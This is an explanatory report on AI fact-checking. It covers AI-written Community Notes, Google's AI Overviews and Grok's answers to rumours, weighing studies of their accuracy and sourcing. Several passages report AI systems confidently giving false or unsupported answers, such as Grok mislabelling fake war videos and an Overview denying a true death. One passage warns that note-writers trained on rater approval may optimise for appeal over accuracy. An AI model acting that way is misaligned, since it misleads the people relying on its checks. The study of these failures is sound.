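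R Street found a large difference in the opposite direction. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including posts that few raters will see. Human notes on the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's test did about twice as well as human notes in general. R Street's figures therefore reflect the choice of post as well as the quality of the note.

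All these results measure whether raters approved of the notes, and Li and Bakker did not check the notes for accuracy. Raters who had criticisms called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but a well-written note with respectable links could mislead people on both sides. The main reason to expect approved notes to be accurate is an earlier study of human-written notes, which found that 97% of those it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

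### One night, 82 photos

A note-writing program has to fit its answer into 280 characters. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes a more ambitious tool, an AI agent that worked through 82 photos from X overnight without supervision. Caulfield has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers and had tuned this one on a couple of hundred examples.

One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not go on sale until June 2005.

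Another picture showed President Kennedy with a back brace, in a post claiming that the brace had caused his death. Caulfield manually added a test for an AI watermark, which was positive. The finished check also included the facts that Kennedy did wear a brace and that its role in his death is disputed. This is more useful than a verdict of "false", which could leave readers thinking the brace was invented too.

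Caulfield read all 82 checks and judged them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do", but said they still need human validation. That judgment is an experienced practitioner's opinion of his own tool. Nobody checked the same photos by hand for comparison, and Caulfield gives no count of errors. Many of the checks relied on earlier work by human fact-checkers, which he considers normal because old fakes keep returning.

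Photos also suit this method because a fake often has an earlier original or contains an object that someone can date, while a written rumour may have neither. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how hard it is to check election rumours with a bot. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official has already published. A person with direct knowledge usually has to investigate events that have only just happened.

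Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. That could be right even if the difficulties DiResta describes persist, because automation would free people to make the phone calls that software can't replace.

### AI writes and people rate

Li and colleagues propose that both models and people write fact-checks, while human raters still decide which ones the public sees. Models would cover the huge number of minor and repeated claims, and people would write about breaking news, specialist subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how others will read them.

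The ratings would also train the models. One model would learn to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note, and a formula would turn those predictions into an expected helpfulness score. The writing model would then receive a reward for notes with high expected scores. Li and colleagues name four risks in their plan and suggest ways to reduce them:

| Risk | Suggested remedy |
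|---|---|
| Models learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong | Two AI models argue for and against a note while a person rates it |
| People lose interest in writing notes | AI assistants help them research and draft |
| Notes converge on one bland, inoffensive style | Training also rewards new approaches |
| Raters can't keep up with the volume | X reuses approved notes when a claim returns, and screens out near-duplicates |

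X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes displayed per day had risen by 86% a year later. The largest AI writer, X's own Community Writer, drafted about 240,000 notes in four weeks of June 2026. It submitted about 40,000 of them, and X displayed about 3,600. At Forethought's price of 1 to 10 cents a draft, each displayed note would have cost between 67 cents and $6.70. Extensive searches and image analysis would add to that, but the total could still be well below $18, the low end of R Street's range for human work.

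Raters have coped better than Li and colleagues feared. The Community Writer skips posts that are unlikely to earn a displayed note, discards weak drafts, and deletes submitted notes whose first ratings are poor. As a result, its notes made up 52% of those displayed but received only 22% of all ratings. However, DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of notes are stuck waiting for more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) therefore proposes changing how X selects notes instead of writing more of them.

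Human writers kept writing a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, when R Street's data end. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw a good AI note and felt no need to add another. But some writers may never have seen the post, and others may have stopped trying to compete.

The risk of sameness looks more serious, because one source writes so many of the notes. In May 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of all displayed notes, and described the people running them as hobbyists and researchers. In October DiResta reported that X ran the six accounts that use the Community Writer, and that they produced 55% of displayed notes in September. Raters still choose which notes appear, but they now choose largely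 from drafts by X, whose power over fact-checking the system was meant to limit.

The Community Writer's design also makes the first risk more pressing. X trains one of its writing models on what raters found helpful, and other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Both steps favor notes that raters will like. Miller and colleagues report only approvals, ratings and views, so their figures can't show whether the notes have become more accurate or only more appealing to raters.

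### Checking the whole web

Forethought proposes extending such notes to any web page. A browser would mark a doubtful claim and show a short note with evidence and links. Software would predict which notes a large majority of readers would find helpful and display them before anyone had rated them. Readers' reactions would serve as a later check. This would be faster, but it would give up some of the human control that Li and colleagues consider essential.

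Forethought thinks cost and technology are smaller obstacles than adoption and trust. Most people won't install a tool to check what they read, so a browser or platform would probably have to build it in. Readers would also need to trust good versions of the tool and distrust misleading ones.

A second tool would track how reliable public figures are. It would collect their past statements, compare factual claims with primary sources, check whether they kept their promises and their predictions came true, and rate them on the results. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars per person. People with bad ratings would attack the tool and might sue, so its methods would have to be open to inspection. It would also have to detect when people deleted old mistakes or avoided saying anything that could be wrong. A useful rating needs at least hundreds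 of past claims, so the tool could rate politicians but not an ordinary person sharing an anecdote.

Tracing claims to their origin would help especially with anecdotes. Software would split a text into separate claims, follow each one back through links and citations, and rate the reliability of every step. It could then show readers, for example, that twenty posts about the same event all go back to one person who didn't see it. That would be useful even if nobody could establish what had happened.

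But errors accumulate. If the software identifies each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets a chain of five steps right only about 77% of the time. Forethought adds that the system would be most useful once it covered a large part of the web, which makes it hard to start. It suggests beginning with parts that are useful on their own, such as a database of claims from Wikipedia or from scientific papers.

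Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a change in incentives. In simple terms, a false claim is worth posting if:

$$G > pL$$

Here $G$ is what the person gains from the claim, $p$ is the chance of exposure, and $L$ is what they lose if exposed. Cheap checking raises $p$. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 50, lying benefits the person on average when the chance of exposure is 10%, but not when it is 40%. Forethought hopes that enough checking could move a whole society towards a state in which people usually do better by being honest.

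The argument works best for people with a reputation to protect, and Forethought applies it mainly to those who aren't anonymous. Someone who can replace a banned or discredited account within minutes loses little by being caught. AI also makes false stories easier to produce, and Forethought acknowledges that it could make the situation much worse. If people use the same models to write rumours and to check them, easier checking may only keep pace with the supply of rumours.

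## The case that AI answers in search repeat the sourcing problem

People who doubt a post often look it up on Google, where the first thing they see may be an AI Overview. Critics argue that the Overview can replace one unsupported claim with another. A Facebook post about a neighbour's daughter's friend looks like gossip, while an Overview is a fluent answer at the top of a familiar page, with links that make it look well supported. But nobody reads the Overview before it appears, the links don't always support it, and some lead to the kind of post the reader was trying to check. Critics also say that Overviews take visitors away from the websites that verify information.

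### How Google builds an AI Overview

Google's systems decide for each search whether to show an Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), one should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google tries not to show Overviews for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, or for "data voids", searches for which the web has little good information. It may also not show them for breaking news. Google doesn't publish its thresholds, so researchers have to infer them by running searches.

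How often a search produces an Overview varies widely. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports Overviews for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' searches, but for only 8.1% of trending searches and 4.8% of those that had started trending within the past five days. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports them for 96.4% of 3,611 health questions. Wording also mattered in the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran, where 84.3% of questions beginning with "how" produced an Overview, compared with 39.8% of those beginning with "did". On these figures, someone who asks whether an hour-old rumour is true may well get only ordinary links, while someone who asks how a vaccine affects the heart will probably get an Overview.

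Google can also change its approach to a subject without announcing it. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search*, and found that the share of Covid searches with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the AI answers about Covid came with references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. They used just 74 different Covid searches, repeated across many countries, so the figures may not hold for Covid questions in general.

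Gemini writes Overviews with help from Google's ordinary ranking systems. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that the system may run several related searches for one question, which the company calls query fan-out, and that it looks for supporting pages while it generates the answer. Links appear beside individual paragraphs or bullet points. The median Overview in Xu and colleagues' data had eight references, but Grossman and colleagues note that Google shows only three until the reader asks for more. Query fan-out may explain why 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, even though Google describes Overviews as "backed up by top web results".

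Users can't turn Overviews off, but they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that Overviews "can and will make mistakes." It advises people to open the links and compare other results, but that advice helps only if the links support the answer.

### Correct answers without support

In April 2026 the New York Times published a test of Google's AI Overviews that it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI company. The article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.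 Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

One test question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three links led to a Facebook post in which Marley's daughter shared photos from a visit but gave no opening date. Another led to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Facebook was the second most cited site in the test, and Reddit was the fourth. Google cited Facebook only slightly more often in inaccurate answers (7%) than in accurate ones (5%). A Facebook page can also belong to a museum or a city council, so a Facebook link doesn't necessarily lead to an anecdote.

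Google objected that Oumi's questions contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test OpenAI built for AI models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI kept questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so Overviews probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary searches. The New York Times' estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is therefore doubtful, because it applies the error rate from a deliberately hard test to all Google searches, including those that produce no Overview. Oumi also didn't test how often people would have found the right answer in the ordinary results.

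A further problem is that Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi, to judge whether a page supported an answer. Agnoli and colleagues used the same model on health questions and measured its mistakes by having people judge 100 statements. HallOumi accepted 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported, and rejected 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported. It was therefore too strict overall. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

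$$s = \frac{o + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Here $o$ is the share of statements that HallOumi accepted (47.1%), $a$ is the share of supported statements that it accepts (76.1%), and $b$ is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects (90.9%). The corrected figure, $s$, is the estimated share of statements that are actually supported, and it comes to 56.7%. Because the sample of human judgments was small, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 69%.

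If HallOumi had made mistakes at the same rates in Oumi's test, the share of correct answers without full support would have been about 20% in October and 48% in February. These aren't real estimates, because the questions and scoring differed, but they show that a strict grader can exaggerate how many answers lack support without producing the increase between the two tests. The grader's mistakes could explain the increase only if Gemini 3's answers were harder for it to judge than Gemini 2's.

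### Why estimates of support differ so much

Xu and colleagues' figure of 11.0% unsupported claims is much lower. Of all claims, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, 1.4% were ones on which the cited pages conflicted, and 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages. In one contradicted claim, an Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would only loop around it. An AI model did this checking too, but when two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with 98. Some of the apparent errors weren't real, such as those involving weather pages that had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

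Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for only 56.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from how they decided whether a claim was supported. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview backed it. Agnoli and colleagues checked each paragraph or bullet point only against the pages linked to it, so a true claim beside the wrong link failed. Their rule is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the link next to a sentence.

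| Test | Questions | Pages that had to support the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | 4,326 hard factual questions | Those linked in the answer | 44% of correct answers fully supported |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | Any page cited in the Overview | 89.0% of claims supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | Those linked to the particular statement | About 57% of checkable statements supported |

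The questions also differed. Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and came from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations that OpenAI built to test AI models. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which were mostly short, and only 74 of their Overviews were about health.

In Agnoli and colleagues' data, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation, and 9.4% of Overviews cited nothing. The share citing nothing was 17.6% for questions where a poor answer could do the most harm and 6.4% for those where it could do the least. The gap was much smaller among shorter questions, at 7.5% and 4.3%, so question length explains a good part of it.

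Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against lists that doctors had written for each question. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and most of the accuracy points they lost were for leaving things out. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews contained such a claim. In emergencies, 94.9% of Overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency.

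These grades were unrelated to how well the links supported the answers. Overviews without any sources did about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training, or that it may find links to match an answer it has already written, but they could not test either idea. If they are right, the links show where similar information appears but not where the answer came from. The result also weakens part of the critics' case, because missing support mainly makes an answer harder to check and is poor evidence that the answer is wrong.

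### Whether Overviews use worse sources than ordinary search

Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cited more low-credibility sites than appeared in ordinary results, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse. In Xu and colleagues' study, the sites cited in Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.645 for those on the first page of results.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered about a fifth of the links, and combined medium and low credibility into one "low" group. Xu and colleagues used a continuous score built from several expert and public ratings. That score covered 60.5% of links in Overviews and 51.8% of those on the first page.

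An invented example shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose that 80 of 100 links in Overviews go to high-credibility sites and 20 to medium-credibility sites, while 100 ordinary results include 85 high, 5 medium and 10 low. If medium and low are combined, Overviews look worse, with 20 links rated below high, against 15 for ordinary results. If high counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0, Overviews look better, with an average of 0.9 against 0.875.

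The two studies also used different searches. Aral and colleagues used fixed sets of questions in up to 243 countries, while Xu and colleagues used trending American searches, about half of them on sport. Social media, forums and video sites made up 41.4% of the links on the first page of results for the trending searches, compared with 14.2% of the links in Overviews. Such sites can score poorly (Facebook's score is 0.407), so Overviews may have looked good partly because they were compared with a weak first page.

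The advantage disappears where ordinary search is strong. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages in Overviews scored slightly lower than the top five results for each health question on four of six criteria, including whether a qualified author or institution stood behind the page and whether it disclosed conflicts of interest. Google cited WebMD and Healthline relatively more often in Overviews, and the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less. For searches about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results. These differences are all small. Citing better sources also wouldn't necessarily make the claims better supported, because Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a site's credibility and whether its pages backed the claims.

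This evidence doesn't establish how often Overviews rely on anecdotes. Xu and colleagues left social media pages out of their support check because the sites block automated visits. If those pages had backed every unsupported claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would have fallen from 11.0% to about 5.3%. But "supported" would then mean only that somebody on Facebook or Reddit had made the same claim. Agnoli and colleagues also had to leave out Reddit and Quora threads, so both teams know least about the sources most likely to contain personal stories.

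### How a self-published page enters an answer

A page can appear as a link in an Overview if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short extract. These are the only technical requirements, so a personal blog can qualify.

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested this by publishing a blog post about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. When he searched for the topic a day later, Google's answer listed him first and cited his victory. Google told the New York Times that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make.

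Google has a point, since Germain chose a subject on which his page had no competition. But in the first few hours of a new rumour, the only pages about it may be the ones that repeat it. Grossman and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua before it had taken place. The Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won. This is a single example, and Google seldom shows Overviews for such recent topics.

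AI Overviews can also deny true news. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died after seeing a news story that mentioned his death. The Overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail article about it. A reader who trusts Overviews to expose rumours could therefore reject an accurate report.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children and examined over 2,100 sources cited in Overviews and in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. It concluded that both features treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*. Google replied that the searches were contrived and that it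 couldn't reproduce the results. Common Sense Media receives funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which both have an interest in Google's competitors, though it says that funders have no role in its testing.

Google may have to answer for such mistakes in court. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026), published by the technology site Engadget in June 2026, reports a ruling against the company. A search engine that writes its own answers is harder to defend as a neutral guide to other people's pages.

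### Searching for a false story

Even ordinary search results can mislead people who look up a false story. In 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues published five experiments in *Nature* under the title *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. People encouraged to search for information about a false news article became more likely to believe it, and the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. Reliable outlets may not have covered a false story yet, so searching for its distinctive wording can bring up other pages that repeat it.

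An AI Overview could help by putting a fact-checker's finding at the top of the page, where people see it without having to choose the right link. It could also make matters worse by combining several copies of a rumour into what looks like an independent answer. The audits of Overviews can't show which happens more often, because they recorded what Google displayed, not what readers believed afterwards.

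Aral and colleagues describe two experiments with other AI search tools in which people using the tool finished their tasks in half the time. They were about as accurate as people using ordinary search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting the system's confidence level reduced this over-reliance without slowing people down. In another large experiment, adding links to an AI answer made people trust it more, even when the links were wrong or invented. The increase was greater among people with less education.

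These findings suggest that a wrong Overview could be more persuasive than a page of doubtful links, because it looks like a finished answer and few people check it, but they don't show how much more persuasive it would be for a real rumour. Some Overviews also give a definite answer to questions the evidence can't settle. Grossman and colleagues searched for 1,000 debate questions, such as whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis, and 33.4% of the resulting Overviews opened with a yes or a no.

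### What happens to the websites that Google cites

Overviews could also affect how much verified information exists. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how Overviews change people's behaviour. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension that tracked their searches for up to two weeks. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned 396 participants to see Google as usual, 374 to see it with Overviews removed and the other results moved up to fill the space, and 295 to use AI Mode. So many people dropped out of the AI Mode group that they treat its results as exploratory.

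| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google had an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click, where Google had an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google had no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When an Overview appeared, it reduced unpaid clicks to outside sites by about 38%. About 42% of searches triggered an Overview, so clicks across all searches fell by less, from 0.64 to 0.52, or about 19%. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. In later figures, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and reported that links inside Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks. The last row of the table is a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

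Google says that people who use Overviews search more and are more satisfied, and that those who still click through to a site spend longer there. The experiment supported none of these claims. The two main groups searched about equally often and gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that the updated analysis also found no measurable difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they returned to the search page.

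A survey after two weeks is a crude way to measure a benefit, though. Over 95% of people in the two groups noticed no change in their search page or weren't sure, and someone who saves ten seconds on a search may not rate Google any higher for it. The participants in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) were desktop users from a website that pays people to take part in research, and fewer took part than the roughly 1,500 planned in the registration. The experiment also didn't test whether people with Overviews ended up with more correct information or less, which is the question that matters most here.

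Wikipedia may have lost readers too. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan estimated that Overviews reduced traffic to its English articles by about 15%. They compared the change in traffic to English articles with the change for corresponding articles in other languages, which Overviews presumably had not affected, and attributed the difference to Overviews. Agarwal and Sen point out that this method can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. If English speakers were quicker to replace Wikipedia with chatbots, that would look like an effect of Overviews.

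Critics conclude that Overviews weaken the people who produce verified information. If a newspaper spends a week checking a rumour and Google puts the conclusion in an Overview, the newspaper still has to pay its reporters but may lose visits to the article. Someone who invents a story has almost no costs to recover. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cited, so many of the sites earn at least some of their income from visits. They warn of a loop in which publishers earn less and produce less, Google relies more on posts by ordinary users, and its answers get worse.

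Publishers show signs of financial harm. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers that found a median 10% drop in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and a travel blog, The Planet D, closed after its traffic fell by 90%. But the survey can't separate the effect of Overviews from other causes, and people remember the two cases partly because they are extreme.

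Publishers have few good ways to respond. They can block Google from using their pages to train future Gemini models or to support answers in the Gemini chatbot. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN and Reuters, that used this block and never appeared among the chatbot's sources. Google says the block does not affect Overviews, yet sites that use it also appeared less often there than in ordinary results. The researchers could not explain why. To keep their text out of Overviews, publishers must restrict the extracts Google can show or leave its search results altogether, and they could lose more visitors either way. If enough careful publishers withdraw, Google's answers will have to rely more on the sources that remain.

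So far, however, these researchers have measured lost clicks, not lost reporting. Agarwal and Sen do not give separate results for news organisations or fact-checkers, and a lost click on a football score doesn't reduce the checking of rumours. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so fewer visits would harm it mainly by leaving it with fewer donors and volunteer editors, which traffic estimates don't measure. Meta's decision to end its American contracts may matter more to professional fact-checkers than Overviews do. And when an Overview accurately gives a fact-checker's conclusion, the reader benefits from the check without visiting the site. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm from lost visits depends on how much checking the visits pay for, which these researchers have not measured.

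## Whether AI checks are accurate on new and unverifiable claims

Google seldom shows an AI Overview for an hour-old rumour, so people who want a quick answer often ask a chatbot in the thread. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message X users sent Grok in the six months after X integrated it, according to Indicator. The answers are fairly reliable when somebody has already published the relevant evidence, but much less reliable otherwise. Fresh rumours usually lack such evidence, and a stranger's personal story may never have any.

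### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check a post on X between February and September 2025. They also compared the chatbots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers, and ran a survey experiment on whether the answers change beliefs. In September 2026 a later version of the paper, now called *Fact-checking using AI*, revised the February figures. Wack and Warren cite the new ones, which are the ones to use:

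| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing with one another less often in the larger sample. The two Grok figures may also measure slightly different things. The later one is specifically for the Grok-3 model, and the February version found that Grok did better when researchers accessed it directly through software than when it replied as a bot on X.

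Agreement of 58% doesn't mean that Grok was right 58% of the time, because fact-checkers make mistakes too. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, that a fact-checker is right with probability $a$ and Grok with probability $b$, and that their mistakes are independent. The two rates of agreement are then:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.593 \qquad ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.579$$

Solving these gives about 72% for a fact-checker and 68% for Grok. Even a perfect checker would agree with these fact-checkers only 72% of the time. The real ratings weren't limited to true and false, so these figures aren't estimates of accuracy. They do show why Grok's agreement with fact-checkers has to be compared with the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. On a disputed post, Grok predicts one professional's verdict about as well as another professional does, and neither predicts it very well.

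The chatbots also disagree with each other. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they had both checked and opposite ratings to 13.6%. Wack and Warren found more agreement on posts from early 2026, when Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But they counted only claims that Perplexity could settle, which left out the hardest cases. Two chatbots that search the same web can also make the same mistake.

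### Better evidence or a better model

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether a more capable model would solve the problem. It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they had too little information.

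The researchers scored each rating with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For each rating, precision, $P$, is the share of claims given that rating that were rated correctly. Recall, $R$, is the share of claims warranting that rating that received it. Macro F1 averages the six ratings' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

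In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they used only what they had learned in training. Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, added little and sometimes lowered the score. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's search-enabled models did worse than their ordinary versions and hardly ever cited a page. Scores improved most when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised them by 233% on average across all the models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

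Each summary, however, included PolitiFact's verdict. When the system retrieved six summaries for a claim, they included the matching one 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its rating. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The test shows that models can recognise an old claim and report what fact-checkers concluded about it, which is useful when rumours return. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that models may do worse on it.

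The models were also released between July 2024 and March 2025, so their low scores without help are a poor guide to current chatbots. The finding about evidence has held up better. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a checker built on a model with only 4 billion parameters. The checker plans web searches, summarises the pages it finds, and searches again if the evidence is thin before giving a verdict. It was right on 76.4% of claims in AVeriTeC, a standard set of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems built on GPT-4o and on a Llama model more than 17 times its model's size. Careful searching can evidently make up for a weaker model if there is evidence to find.

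### Claims less than a day old

Most tests of AI fact-checking use old claims because it is already known whether they are true. For *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026), Arya, Yenne and Kumar hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old. They compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with those of their program, RealTiCheck, using the evidence available at the time.

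RealTiCheck writes five search questions about a claim, including some meant to find evidence against it, and takes the top ten results for each. It splits the articles into passages, and a language model judges whether the passages support the claim. The user sets how much of the evidence must support the claim before the program labels it "supported". With a threshold of 75%, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts. With a threshold of 25%, the program missed fewer supported claims and had an F1 score of 0.83 for the "supported" verdict.

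The professional fact-checkers also found these claims difficult. The first two disagreed on 47 of the 174 claims and a third had to decide, according to Sprawdzam To's *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article by Polish fact-checkers who read the detailed results. The article also questions a university press release that reported 87% agreement between the program and the fact-checkers. The closest figure in the paper is an F1 score of 0.87, which covers only the 127 claims on which the first two fact-checkers agreed.

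"Not supported" verdicts were much less reliable than "supported" ones. At one setting, fact-checkers agreed with 84% of the program's "supported" verdicts but disagreed with about seven in ten of its "not supported" ones. If these figures cover all the claims, the fact-checkers must have found support for between 70% and 84% of them. A program that always answered "supported" would have an F1 score between 0.82 and 0.91 for that verdict, so RealTiCheck's score of 0.83 is little evidence that it can pick out unsupported claims. It did do well on a measure that counts both verdicts equally, but that was on older benchmark claims.

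Arya and colleagues designed the program to report whether evidence supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. A fact-checker could use it to find sources quickly, but a reader might take "not supported" to mean "false".

### Why finding nothing means little in the first hour

A search that finds no confirmation counts against a claim only if confirmation would probably exist by now. Let $p$ be the chance that the claim is true before anyone searches, $c_T$ the chance that a search would find an apparent confirmation if the claim were true, and $c_F$ the chance that it would find one if the claim were false. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the claim is true becomes:

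$$\frac{p(1-c_T)}{p(1-c_T) + (1-p)(1-c_F)}$$

As an invented example, suppose $p$ is 50% and $c_F$ is 5%. If a search an hour after a real explosion would have a 30% chance of finding a report of it, finding nothing lowers the chance that the explosion happened only from 50% to 42%. If a search after a day would have a 95% chance of finding one, finding nothing lowers it from 50% to 5%.

Waiting may not make a published report of a private event any more likely. If a neighbour's cat really disappeared, the chance of a report might stay at 6%, so finding none would leave the probability that the story is true close to 50%. A checker that treats a lack of coverage as a sign of falsehood will therefore wrongly reject true personal stories and early eyewitness reports, such as Athar's tweet about the helicopter.

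Finding pages can be just as misleading if they only repeat the rumour or accurately report something closely related. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a claim about how many people joined a protest. The program finds an article that confirms the protest took place but gives no attendance figure, and counts it as support for the claim.

Community Notes rarely appear in time to help users who ask Grok about a post. Wack and Warren looked at 968 posts that users had asked Grok about and that eventually received a visible note. Only 55 had one before the first question, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question.

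### Grok during two wars

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 shows what happens in those hours. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* identified about 130,000 posts by Grok about the conflict. Some were replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 answers.

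Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute, so whether a reader got a wrong one was partly luck. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to explain that the video was fake, but it still gave some wrong answers.

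Reliable news could make the answers worse. When users asked about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok drew on reporting from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek and replied that the footage appeared real. The reports of strikes on Israel were accurate, but they did not show that the video was real.

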